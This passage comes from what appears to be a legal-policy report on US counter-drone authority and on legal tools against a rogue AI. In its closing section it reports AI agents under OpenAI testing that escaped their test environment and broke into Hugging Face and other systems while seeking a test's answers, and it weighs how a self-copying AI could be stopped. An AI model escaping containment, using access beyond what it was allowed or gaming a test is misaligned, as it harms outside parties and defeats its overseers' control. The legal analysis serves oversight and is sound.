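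The police department's approving official and lawyers sign a detailed plan for the counter-drone operation, which is due by 8 November. The police department does not need approval from the Justice Department or Homeland Security, and may proceed if they do not reply. But it must coordinate with the FAA, and the FBI can order a postponement if the operation conflicts with a federal one. If a federal team also covers the event, that team takes the lead.

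On the day, a receiver picks up a drone flying towards the stands. The officer checks that it does not belong to the broadcaster or anyone else with permission to fly, and warns the pilot if she has the time and equipment. She must then choose the least disruptive method that will work. She decides to take over the control link and land the drone in a closed car park. She must send the command herself, because an uncertified officer could not do it even under a certified colleague's supervision.

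The officer's commander can order her to stop, but cannot order her to act if she judges that the threat is not credible or that the response would be disproportionate. The department may not punish her for refusing in good faith. The programme in Peru had no such safeguard, and the Americans who doubted that the missionary plane was a smuggler's could not prevent the shooting.

The department notifies the FAA's designated contact within five minutes of activating the system, or as soon as practicable, and again when the action ends. The contact can alert controllers to a jammer or a falling drone near an airport. Poor coordination by federal agencies had contributed to the closure of airspace near El Paso that February, which showed the need for these notifications. The department must submit a written report by Tuesday and delete the intercepted signals within 180 days unless an exception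 applies, such as a prosecution. Ordinary search law governs the drone once it is on the ground, so detectives may need a warrant to examine its memory card.

If a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there is no time for this procedure, a certified officer may act first. The officer's department then has two hours to complete the notifications.

### When an officer breaks the rules

The rule applies the $100,000 fine to failures to coordinate in advance, notify air traffic control or file 48-hour reports. A department pays nothing for its first procedural lapse if it reports the lapse itself and tried in good faith to comply. For other breaches, such as keeping intercepted signals too long, the FBI can suspend an officer's certificate or the department's accreditation.

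Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an officer who breaks the rule does not automatically lose her protection from the criminal laws. The Attorney General decides whether she does. A late report probably leaves the exemption intact, because the takeover was lawful when the officer carried it out. An officer who never took the training is in a much worse position, because Congress made training a condition of acting at all. The question of whether a breach ends the protection also arose in Peru, after pilots ignored the required procedures.

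The Attorney General's view should be decisive for federal prosecutions, which the Justice Department controls, but it may not settle other cases. A pilot whose signals the police intercepted could sue under the Wiretap Act, or a state prosecutor could bring charges under state law, and a judge would then have to decide whether the exemption applied.

### The radio law that Congress left out

Congress did not include section 333 of the Communications Act among the laws it set aside. That section, enacted in 1990, forbids any "person" to interfere willfully or maliciously with the radio communications of a station that is licensed or authorized, or that the US government operates. Jamming is deliberate interference, so an officer could comply fully with the SAFER SKIES Act and still violate section 333.

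The FCC wireless bureau's *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to Development or Operations* (2026) addressed the problem on 2 July 2026, the day after the rule took effect. The bureau first concluded that Section 333 does not bind federal agencies. The Supreme Court presumes that the word "person" in a statute excludes the sovereign unless Congress has shown otherwise, and the bureau found no sign that Congress had. Other parts of the Communications Act leave federal radio stations to the president. When Congress let the FCC regulate devices that cause interference in 1968, it exempted devices for federal use, and a Senate report mentioned military equipment designed to jam signals.

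The bureau did not extend the same presumption to states, although the leading case it cited, *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), protected a state agency. The bureau found that other sections of the Communications Act clearly apply to state and local governments, and that Congress had given no sign of wanting to exempt them from section 333. The FCC had long taken this position, warning in 2014 that federal law contained no exemption for police departments that used jammers.

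The bureau then found another way to protect local police, through the doctrine of derivative immunity. Under this doctrine, someone who acts as the federal government's agent can share its immunity if the government validly authorized him and he stayed within that authority. The bureau decided that police who comply with the SAFER SKIES Act have the necessary relationship with the government, because the government trains and certifies them, approves their equipment, receives their reports, audits them and can fine them.

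CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC on 3 August to reconsider. *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes CTIA's two main objections. CTIA argued that the FCC could not create an exemption from section 333 when Congress had declined to. It also argued that derivative immunity protects only the government's agents, whereas the July rule describes local police as acting independently.

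CTIA has the stronger argument about agency. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a police department working alongside a federal team still acts "under its own certified authority", and federal review of its plan is neither approval nor disapproval. The FCC itself applied a stricter test to contractors, who share the immunity only if a federal agency controls the radio equipment and supervises the operator. No federal agency does this for a city officer with a jammer. Being regulated by the federal government does not make someone its agent. Airline pilots, for example, also have federal certificates and face federal fines, but they do not fly on the government's behalf.

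The police have a stronger argument, which the bureau left undecided. The SAFER SKIES Act expressly lets them disrupt a drone by interfering with the "radio communications used to control" it. If section 333 still forbade that interference, police could not use the permission to jam. Courts are reluctant to find that a new law has displaced an old one without saying so, but they do when the two cannot be reconciled. CTIA can answer that Congress named six laws and left this one out, even though the 2022 proposal had included a way to deal with the radio laws. Even so, a court would probably allow police to jam a drone's control link. The argument is weaker for jamming GPS, and weakest for interfering with bystanders' mobile phones, because Congress let police disrupt the drone's control signals, not other people's communications.

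The FCC issued three other decisions on 2 July. One gave police permission to transmit, which they need under a different section of the Communications Act. It waives 18 parts of the FCC's rules but lasts only 180 days, until about 29 December 2026. Unless the FCC renews it, a department with a certified officer, an approved jammer and an exemption valid until 2031 would still not be allowed to switch the jammer on. Another decision let manufacturers import and sell listed equipment to police and prisons. The third, *Application of Section 333 of the Communications Act to the Testing* (2026), set conditions for private tests of jammers.

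CTIA challenged all four decisions. It wanted lawful radio users to have priority over jammers, and each operation to have a contact who could shut the jammer down if it caused interference. It also wanted police to notify affected networks, coordinate with them or get their approval before deploying a jammer. At a minimum, it argued, the FCC should begin with a monitored pilot programme. Notifying the networks seems a modest request, since departments already plan most operations a month ahead, but requiring their approval would let a phone company block a police operation. The FCC accepted replies on the petitions until 29 September.

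### The World Cup and the first trained officers

The World Cup ran from 11 June to 19 July 2026, with matches in 11 US cities. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the FAA restricted drone flights around the events and pilots who entered without permission risked penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation of the drone and federal charges. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) reported that, according to the July rule, Homeland Security and the FBI had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace across the US venues by 20 June.

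That was about half the 1,210 illegal flights that the FBI had reported detecting at events under its own exemption by July 2025. The comparison is rough, because the World Cup figure also includes Homeland Security's detections and the tournament had unusually heavy monitoring. Many of the pilots may not have known about the restrictions. The figure does not show how many drones were dangerous or how many the authorities stopped.

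The new exemption could have played little part in the World Cup, because local police could use it only from 1 July, and a department that gave the standard 30 days' notice that day could not have begun until after the final. Before the rule, local officers who wanted to do counter-drone work had to go through the FBI, as HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority* (2026) explains. The FBI trained some of them and deputized them to its task forces, where they worked under the federal exemption. It gave priority to officers from the host cities. The July rule keeps the task forces, so a department can still lend officers to the FBI instead of building its own programme.

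By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so most of those agencies had only one trained officer. Only a certified officer may operate the equipment, so one may be enough for a single match but not for protecting a prison around the clock. A shortage of trained federal staff held back the 2018 exemption. Because every local operator must take a course controlled by the FBI, a shortage of course places may now hold back the new one. Agencies with trained officers may help others under written agreements, so one team could protect events in several cities. The published numbers do not show whether a local officer has yet taken over a drone under the new exemption.

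### Private owners

The owner of a power plant or stadium still has no exemption, nor does a security company the owner hires, and the police cannot transfer their exemption to the company. Under the July rule, contractors may maintain a department's equipment and help with training, but they may not decide that a drone is a threat or operate a jammer. The rule also forbids "turnkey" services, in which a company runs the system and the police supervise only in name.

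An owner can watch for drones with cameras and radar, subject to the FCC's rules on transmitters, and can ask the police for protection. The owner can also put up fixed netting, which the rule does not treat as intercepting a drone. But the police generally cannot give the owner a live feed of information decoded from a drone's signals. If the police learn from the signals where the pilot is standing, they could send an officer there, but usually could not share the location with a plant's guards just to keep them informed.

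There is a reasonable case for excluding site owners from the extension. A jammer can disrupt emergency radios and aircraft, and a private guard answers to an employer who puts protecting the site above almost everything else. But a remote power plant may be an hour from the nearest trained officer, and a drone can cross its fence in seconds. Letting owners detect drones would be a safer first step, and the 2022 proposal would have allowed them approved detection equipment but no jammers.

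Congress left open whether owners of critical infrastructure should get counter-drone powers. The departments must report on whether state and local agencies can fully protect that infrastructure and, if they cannot, recommend how to extend the powers to its owners. To supply evidence, the July rule requires police to count requests from infrastructure and airport owners and explain why any went unmet. The count will miss owners who never ask because they know no local officer is trained.

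### Drones without a radio link

Congress built much of the exemption around the signals between a drone and its pilot, but some drones no longer send any by radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and the drone's video as light. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used such drones because radio jammers do not affect them. An autonomous drone can fly without a pilot's commands by following a stored route or using a camera to recognize landmarks and targets.

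With either kind of drone, a radio receiver has no control signal to decode, so it cannot identify the drone or locate the pilot. Police can still detect the drone with radar or cameras, which never needed an exemption. They cannot jam a control link that does not use radio, or take it over by transmitting false commands. Jamming GPS may divert an autonomous drone that navigates by satellite, but not one that steers by camera. A warning may be useless if nobody is controlling the drone.

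The exemption still legally covers these drones. It applies to an "unmanned aircraft" as well as to a complete system with a controller, and the July rule defines control communications to include those sent by wire. An officer could therefore lawfully intercept the signals in a fibre-optic cable, but she would first have to find the cable and tap it while it was moving. In practice, that leaves physical methods such as nets, projectiles and lasers, so she would rely mainly on the exemption from the Aircraft Sabotage Act and have little use for the one from the Wiretap Act and the pen/trap statute.

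Physical methods are also the hardest to use over a crowd. The July rule forbids any mitigation that creates a greater risk to the public than the drone does. If a camera-guided drone is hovering above a full stand, an officer may have no lawful and effective way to stop it until it starts to dive. She may also not be certified to use nets or projectiles, or the approved lists may not include any. The federal departments can add new categories and courses without going back to Congress, but a falling drone would still endanger spectators.

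## The El Paso airspace closure of February 2026

A laser can bring down a drone that ignores jammers. In early 2026 the US government began using one near El Paso, a Texas city of nearly 700,000 people on the Mexican border. On 9 February, border officers at Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the city's airport, fired it at objects they took for drug cartels' drones. Several news organizations later reported that the targets were party balloons. The next night the FAA closed the airspace over the city, reportedly because it was not yet convinced that the laser was safe near passenger planes. The departments involved were already exempt from the old criminal laws, so those laws played little part in what went wrong.

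### The loan, the shot and the closure

The laser, a 20-kilowatt weapon called LOCUST, belonged to the Pentagon. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved lending it to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of Homeland Security, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. A beam that misses a drone keeps going and could injure a pilot or damage a plane. The FAA and the Pentagon had scheduled a meeting on the safety questions for 20 February, ASIS reported.

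The FAA objected before the meeting. *Inside the Debacle That Led to the Closure of El Paso's Airspace* (Demirjian, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 6 February email in which the agency's top lawyer warned a Pentagon official that using the laser without restricting flights created "a grave risk of fatalities or permanent injuries". CBP fired the laser three days later. On 10 February the lawyer notified 14 government employees, including senior Pentagon officials and White House national security staff, that the FAA intended to close the airspace.

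According to *The Night the Government Closed the Skies Over El Paso* (Kelly, Hobbs and Mata, 2026), the airport's control tower received an alert at about nine on the evening of the closure. The airspace would close in two and a half hours and stay closed for 10 days, for "special security reasons". The alert also warned that the government might use deadly force against an aircraft that posed an imminent threat. One controller began calling air ambulance services while another told pilots to leave the area. The city manager woke the mayor to tell him.

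The ban applied below 18,000 feet within 10 nautical miles, and the FAA lifted it after 7 hours and 24 minutes, according to Flightradar24's *FAA closes El Paso airspace* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that airlines cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, and that some medical evacuation flights had to take other routes. Demirjian and colleagues attribute the reversal to White House pressure on FAA administrator Bryan Bedford. Dagens' *Pentagon shoots down ICE drone*, citing Reuters, reports that the Pentagon had postponed further tests until a safety review.

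The FAA has not explained why it chose 10 days for the closure. ASIS noted that the airspace would have reopened the day after the planned safety meeting, and an Army official told the local congresswoman, Veronica Escobar, that the laser trial had 10 days left. Either could explain the length if the FAA wanted to keep planes away until somebody had settled the safety question.

### Conflicting accounts

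Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy instead attributed the closure to an incursion by cartel drones, saying that the FAA and the military had acted and that "the threat has been neutralized". But a US official told NPR that CBP had shot down what now appeared to be a mylar party balloon, according to Michigan Public (2026). CNN reported four balloons, according to Aerospace News. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) states that the laser hit nothing.

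The sources for the balloon story are anonymous, but several newsrooms found them separately. The timing also casts doubt on Duffy's account, because CBP fired on Monday and the closure began late on Tuesday. If officers had already dealt with the threat, there was little reason to ground a city's flights for the next 10 days.

The agencies also disagreed about who had warned whom. Administration officials told reporters that the FAA had closed the airspace without warning the White House or the Pentagon, but the emails in the New York Times report contradict this. Flying Magazine's *Anti-Drone Laser Test Prompted El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026) says CBS News's sources reported that the FAA had received notice of the laser's use. That may well be true, since the FAA's lawyer knew of the plans by 6 February, but it does not show that the FAA had agreed to them.

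Eleven days after the shot, Duffy said that closing the airspace had not been a mistake and that he did not think poor communication was to blame. These claims seem hard to reconcile, because if the FAA was right to close the airspace, then another agency had used a weapon whose risks the FAA had not finished assessing.

### Whose exemption covered the shot

Section 130i, the Defense Department's exemption, authorizes only that department's personnel and contractors, so it does not cover CBP officers. Section 124n, the 2018 exemption, most likely applied, because it authorizes Homeland Security personnel and lists border security among its missions. Both exemptions authorize people acting for a stated purpose, regardless of who owns the weapon.

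The answer is less clear if soldiers helped to choose the target or fire the laser. Demirjian and colleagues write that the border agents worked alongside military personnel. Any soldier who took part would have needed to rely on section 130i, and Fort Bliss or something on it would have had to qualify as a covered facility or asset. The Pentagon seems to have regarded the operation as partly its own. According to a letter from Senator Duckworth's office (2026), Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for the Pentagon's homeland defence post, relied on section 130i when he told senators that FAA approval had not been necessary.

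If the target was a party balloon, the officers probably needed no exemption to destroy it. Both exemptions cover unmanned aircraft, and a party balloon probably doesn't count as an aircraft, so the law against aircraft sabotage wouldn't protect it either. If the target had been a small crewed plane, neither exemption would have covered shooting it down, and the officers would have had to argue that they made an honest mistake and did not willfully destroy a crewed aircraft.

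### Did the agencies coordinate as the law required?

Congress required coordination with the FAA in both exemptions and in a separate aviation law, section 44810 of title 49, which CUAS Hub's *Title 49 U.S. Code Section 44810* (2018) summarizes.

| | Section 130i | Section 124n | Section 44810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Defense Secretary | Homeland Security and Justice | FAA, working with the other departments |
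| When it applies | Before issuing guidance or "otherwise implementing" the exemption, if aviation safety or airspace might be affected | Whenever an action might affect aviation safety or airspace | When agencies develop, test or deploy counter-drone equipment |
| Express FAA veto | No | No | No |

Ditlevson was therefore right that the Pentagon did not need the FAA's approval. But two people with knowledge of a spring 2025 briefing told the New York Times that Pentagon staff had advised the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, that transportation officials could block the laser if they found it unsafe. They said Feinberg felt the Pentagon could go ahead anyway. The Pentagon's spokesman called their account "a total fabrication".

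Coordination still means more than giving notice, as the Pentagon accepted in 2017. Ditlevson said 14 months of coordination had preceded the event. But the FAA said it never received the data it needed for a safety assessment, and the agencies had not yet held their safety meeting. Bedford said in a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

On this evidence, Homeland Security probably breached section 124n. The section's duty applies to each action, and a new laser beside a commercial airport obviously might affect aviation safety. The case against the Pentagon is weaker, because section 130i has no express rule for single actions and CBP fired the shot. Senator Tammy Duckworth argued that section 130i also requires a "risk-based assessment" of the effect on airspace before anyone acts under it. But that assessment is part of choosing which sites to protect, so it does not clearly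 apply to each use of a weapon.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation committee, wrote that using the laser without adequate coordination "likely violated the law". In her letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, she also reported that leaders of the three agencies acknowledged "serious interagency failures and missteps" at a classified briefing on 4 March. Three senior House Democrats, Larsen, Thompson and Smith (2026), had already complained that the departments skipped "required coordination". These letters are claims by the opposition party, not findings, but the agencies' admissions give them some weight. On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the three departments to determine whether officials had complied with the law. None of the inspectors general appears to have published an answer.

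The officers would not necessarily have lost their protection from the criminal laws, since neither exemption clearly removes it for a breach. Officials who knowingly skip the required coordination can face a civil fine, but no account of El Paso mentions one.

The FAA had another remedy, its general power over airspace. Its lawyer's warnings did not stop the use of the laser, but the Pentagon reportedly put off further tests after the closure. The closure hurt passengers and hospitals, who had no part in the dispute.

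Most requests go more smoothly. UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* reports that FAA official Liam McKenna told Reuters the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone work with the Pentagon and Homeland Security by November 2026. That number excludes operations that agencies never raised with the FAA.

### The military shoots down a Border Patrol drone

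Just over two weeks after the El Paso closure, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the southeast. Associated Press reporting in the Los Angeles Times dates the shot to Thursday 26 February, while CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* dates it to Wednesday 25 February. The FAA closed the airspace around the town, this time without affecting commercial flights.

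The two agencies and the FAA said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. A preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the Pentagon it was flying there, according to Flying Magazine's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The agencies promised more "cooperation and communication" in their statement (quoted in Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

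The soldiers probably acted legally. They were members of the armed forces, and an unannounced drone near troops on a smuggling route could reasonably look like a threat. But the law also required them to be protecting a covered facility or asset, and the statement did not identify one.

An exemption removes the risk of prosecution, but it does not give officials better information about the target or make exempt agencies agree with one another. Each agency has its own permission and can act without the others' consent. The soldiers at Fort Hancock needed to know that the drone was CBP's, and CBP had that information. In Peru in 2001, the liaison officer had a list that identified the missionaries' plane but didn't consult it. As Congress exempts more agencies, each must keep track of more people who may lawfully fly drones or shoot them down.

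### Safety tests and the laser's return

In March the military demonstrated the laser for the FAA at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The FAA (2026) announced on 10 April that it and the Pentagon had completed a safety assessment and signed an agreement. They concluded that, with proper controls, the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The Pentagon's counter-drone task force declined to release the agreement, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what those controls are. The conclusion suggests that CBP's shot next to an airport two months earlier may have been less dangerous than the FAA feared, but nobody had established that when CBP fired.

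The military's border task force resumed shooting down drones in late August. DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026) reported that it brought down three in two days. The task force said that cartels had used them to support activities that physically threatened troops and border agents. That claim comes from the task force itself, which did not say exactly where it shot the three drones down. By early September it had brought down 11 in less than two weeks. Drone activity fell by three-quarters over the same period, according to military officials cited in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). The shootdowns may have deterred smugglers, or the smugglers may have moved elsewhere or waited.

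In October the FAA temporarily banned unauthorized drone flights at altitudes up to 400 feet within one nautical mile of the entire Mexican border. The ban should make identification easier by keeping hobbyists away. It wouldn't have prevented the mistake at Fort Hancock, because soldiers still need to know which drones are authorized.

### The agreement of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a memorandum of understanding on testing and using counter-drone equipment. A White House task force led the work. The departments did not publish the text, and the Pentagon declined to comment beyond the press release, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

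The announced terms deal mainly with the dispute at El Paso. According to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*, agencies will coordinate technical requirements, field tests and data sharing with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission. The FAA will "quickly review" proposed systems, assess their risks, supply technical data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce them. If the departments had followed this process in January, the FAA would have had its data before CBP received the laser, and the safety meeting would have taken place before the laser was fired.

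The published terms do less to address what happened at Fort Hancock. They describe a review of equipment, and a laser that passes every test can still hit the wrong drone. The announcement mentions "airspace deconfliction", meaning measures to keep operations from interfering with each other, which might include telling soldiers about CBP's flights. It does not specify a shared list of government drones, a call that an operator must make before firing, or a standard for telling a drone from a balloon.

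The announcement also leaves open what happens when the FAA and another department cannot agree. It gives the FAA no veto over the use of a weapon. If the FAA thinks the precautions are inadequate, it may take "its own protective measures, including restricting airspace", as it did over El Paso.

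## What existing law allows against a rogue AI

Congress has passed nothing like the counter-drone exemptions for action against a rogue AI. Anyone who wants to stop one must own the computers involved, have the owner's consent, get a court warrant, or rely on an exception already in the criminal laws. An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what these allow.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions on computers without a person approving each one. They escaped OpenAI's isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to a test. The models fit the definition of a rogue AI because nobody had told them to attack another company and OpenAI's controls had failed to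 contain them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and of part of OpenAI's own research network. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services.

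Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its own tests to the intrusion the next day. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The federal government seems to have had little part in stopping the agents. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said afterwards that the administration was closely monitoring the situation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026).

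Each company could act freely on its own computers. OpenAI could end the tests, read what the agents had written and restrict access to the main model, and it did all three. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its servers. But the CFAA has no exception for a private company that hacks back. Without permission, OpenAI could not lawfully have followed the agents into Hugging Face's servers to clean up after them, nor could Hugging Face have entered OpenAI's network to shut them down at the source.

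The FBI could have worked on either company's computers with that company's permission. It could also have sought court orders for the outside services' records to find out who was running the agents. That help would have been most useful between 16 and 20 July, when OpenAI did not yet know the agents were its own. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion, so nobody needed to break into anyone's computers. An AI that had copied itself onto other people's machines would be a much harder case.

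### The laws that remain

Two of the six main laws that restricted counter-drone work, the Aircraft Sabotage Act and the aircraft piracy statute, protect aircraft. A rogue AI is not an aircraft, so they do not apply unless it is flying one. The satellite-interference law would apply only if somebody blocked a satellite link that the AI was using.

The Wiretap Act, the pen/trap statute and the CFAA still apply. So does the Stored Communications Act, which hardly mattered for drones but could matter for an AI that keeps its files in an account rented from a service provider.

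These laws protect the owners of the computers a rogue AI runs on and the people whose messages pass through them, not the AI itself. An officer who wants to delete a copy therefore has to ask whose computer it is on.

### The CFAA's exception for police

Section 1030(f) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or a US intelligence agency. For example, an FBI agent who hacks into a suspect's computer under a warrant does not violate the Act.

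The exception does not supply the authorization, however, so the agent needs another source for it, such as a warrant, the owner's consent or another statute. The Congressional Research Service describes section 1030(f) as disclaiming any application of the CFAA to "otherwise permissible" law enforcement activities. An agent who enters a home computer without a warrant, consent or an emergency has probably violated the Fourth Amendment. If so, her search was not lawfully authorized and the exception does not apply.

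Section 1030(f) lifts a criminal law but, unlike a counter-drone exemption, does not list what officers may do. The argument that criminal laws don't bind officers performing public duties is not a reliable substitute, because the Justice Department insisted in 1994 on analysing each law separately.

The word "protective" in the exception suggests that an agency may act to prevent harm, not only to collect evidence. But the exception covers only law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, is neither, so it depends on consent. The armed forces conduct cyber operations under separate statutes.

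### Reading an AI's traffic and files

Investigators would probably want to read a rogue AI's communications before deleting anything, since one copy's messages might lead them to the others. Several exceptions in the Wiretap Act could allow this. A company that provides a communications service may intercept traffic as far as necessary to protect its own rights or property. The Act also allows interception with the consent of a party to the communication. A company whose server receives an AI's commands is arguably a party, but a company whose server merely relays messages between two copies of the AI is not.

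An exception Congress added in 2001 may not cover a rogue AI. It lets police investigating an intrusion intercept the communications of a "computer trespasser" if the computer's owner agrees and they collect nobody else's messages. The Act defines a trespasser as a "person" who enters a computer without authorization, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and government employees, not software. Police could argue that the company running the AI was the trespasser, or that they reasonably suspected a human hacker, but a careful lawyer would rely on one of the other exceptions where possible.

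The pen/trap statute lets service providers record addressing data to protect their services. During an ongoing criminal attack on a protected computer, senior officials may start recording this data without a court order if they seek one within 48 hours.

A cloud company may look at files stored on its own service, but it may voluntarily give customers' files to the police only to protect its own rights or property, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise the police need a warrant, another court order or, for some records, a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) reports that prosecutors used such a warrant in 2023 to get customer information about the infrastructure of Qakbot, a botnet. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge,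 and it is the closest thing to a self-copying AI that the courts have dealt with.

### Remote-search warrants

Under the Fourth Amendment, officers generally need a warrant to search or seize property. To get one, they must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the property is connected with a crime. The warrant must specifically describe what they will search and seize. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs which judge may issue it.

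Until 2016 a federal magistrate judge could usually authorize searches only within her own district. In 2013 the Justice Department complained that a large botnet might require action in all 94 federal districts, and that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice. The judiciary's rules committee drafted an amendment, which the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* sets out. A judge in a district connected with the crime may now authorize a remote search of computers elsewhere in either of two situations:

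- Someone has used technology to conceal which district the computer or the information is in.
- Investigators are looking into a violation of section 1030(a)(5), the part of the CFAA on damaging computers, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

Officers normally have 14 days to carry out the warrant. They must make reasonable efforts to give a copy to the person whose computer they searched, but a court can let them wait, generally for up to 30 days, or longer if the facts justify it.

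The rule allows officers to search, seize and copy, but it does not mention deletion. In its application for a warrant against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers, the Justice Department argued that deleting the malware was a form of seizure because it would interfere with the owners' control of their routers, which is how the Supreme Court defines a seizure. Hackers had made the routers into instruments of crime, the department argued, and the government may seize such instruments to prevent further crimes. The owners' innocence made no difference, it said, because in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) the court had allowed warrants against the property of people not suspected of a crime.

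Officers usually seize a thing to keep it, so the argument stretches the word "seize". The reading is still reasonable, and judges have repeatedly granted warrants based on it. But the government applied for those warrants under seal, and the owners learned of the searches only afterwards. The first person to argue against this reading would be an owner whose files the FBI had damaged.

### Deleting malware from private computers

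The FBI began with servers running Microsoft's Exchange e-mail software. In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of them and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them return and control the server remotely. Microsoft announced the problem on 2 March, and many owners removed the scripts themselves, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. In April the FBI removed one hacking group's remaining web shells by sending a command through each one that made the server delete the script. The Justice Department warned that the operation did not fix the underlying flaw or remove anything else the hackers had installed.

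Chinese state hackers used the KV Botnet, a network of old routers in homes and small offices, to disguise where their attacks on American infrastructure came from. In December 2023 the FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of these routers and blocked them from contacting the rest of the botnet. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, an owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router, but the router would then be open to reinfection. The next month, according to the Justice Department, the FBI used another botnet's malware, Moobot, to delete files that Russian military hackers had placed on hundreds of routers. It also reversibly changed the routers' firewalls to keep the hackers out.

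The best-documented operation is the one against PlugX, spyware that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used. French police had gained access to the server that controlled one version of it. An FBI agent explained the method in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police requested its internet address. If the computer was in the United States, they sent it a self-delete command that the hackers had built into PlugX. The FBI had first confirmed in tests that the command did not affect the owner's files.

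The Justice Department needed nine successive warrants, from August 2024 to January 2025, to remove the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks, or roughly 33 a day. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the malware's control server since September 2023, but one computer may use many addresses over time, so we can't tell from this figure what share of infected computers the FBI missed. In December, an FBI agent wrote that numerous American computers were still infected.

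The most recent operation of this kind, Operation Masquerade, dealt with routers whose settings Russian military intelligence had changed to steal passwords. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset US routers after a hijacking that affected more than 23 states. The department did not give the number of routers. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* put it in the thousands and reported that the owners did not know about the operation beforehand.

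| Operation | Machines | Time taken | Notice to owners | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shells, April 2021 | Hundreds of servers | Six weeks after Microsoft's announcement | FBI e-mail, directly or through internet providers | Left the flaw and other malware in place |
| KV Botnet, December 2023 | Hundreds of routers | About seven months after a public warning about the hackers | Afterwards; the FBI asked to delay it by up to 60 days | A restart undid the blocking |
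| Moobot, January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Not published | Not published | Temporary firewall changes |
| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 computers and networks | Just over four months | Afterwards, through internet providers | One version, US computers only |
| Operation Masquerade, April 2026 | Thousands, according to iTnews | Hackers active since at least 2024 | Through internet providers | Owners could reverse the changes |

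The number of machines does not seem to be a legal obstacle. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024 under court authority, despite the hackers' attempt to stop it.

The government can sometimes stop a botnet without entering the infected machines. The Congressional Research Service describes how the FBI disabled the devices that controlled Cyclops Blink, a Russian botnet, without entering the thousands of devices under them. In 2014 prosecutors got a civil injunction that made internet registries block the domain names used to control another botnet, GameOver Zeus. An AI whose copies depended on one account or server for instructions would be vulnerable in the same way, but copies that could each operate alone would not be.

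Kelihos, a botnet without a central controller, is a closer comparison to a rogue AI. Its infected computers passed instructions among themselves, so the FBI got warrants to send them new routing information. After that, they communicated only with a server the FBI controlled. This worked because every infected computer accepted the same kind of message.

### One AI in five places

In a hypothetical case, a California developer's AI has copied itself without permission to five kinds of places. Each copy contains the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and software to run them. The developer and the FBI both want every copy gone.

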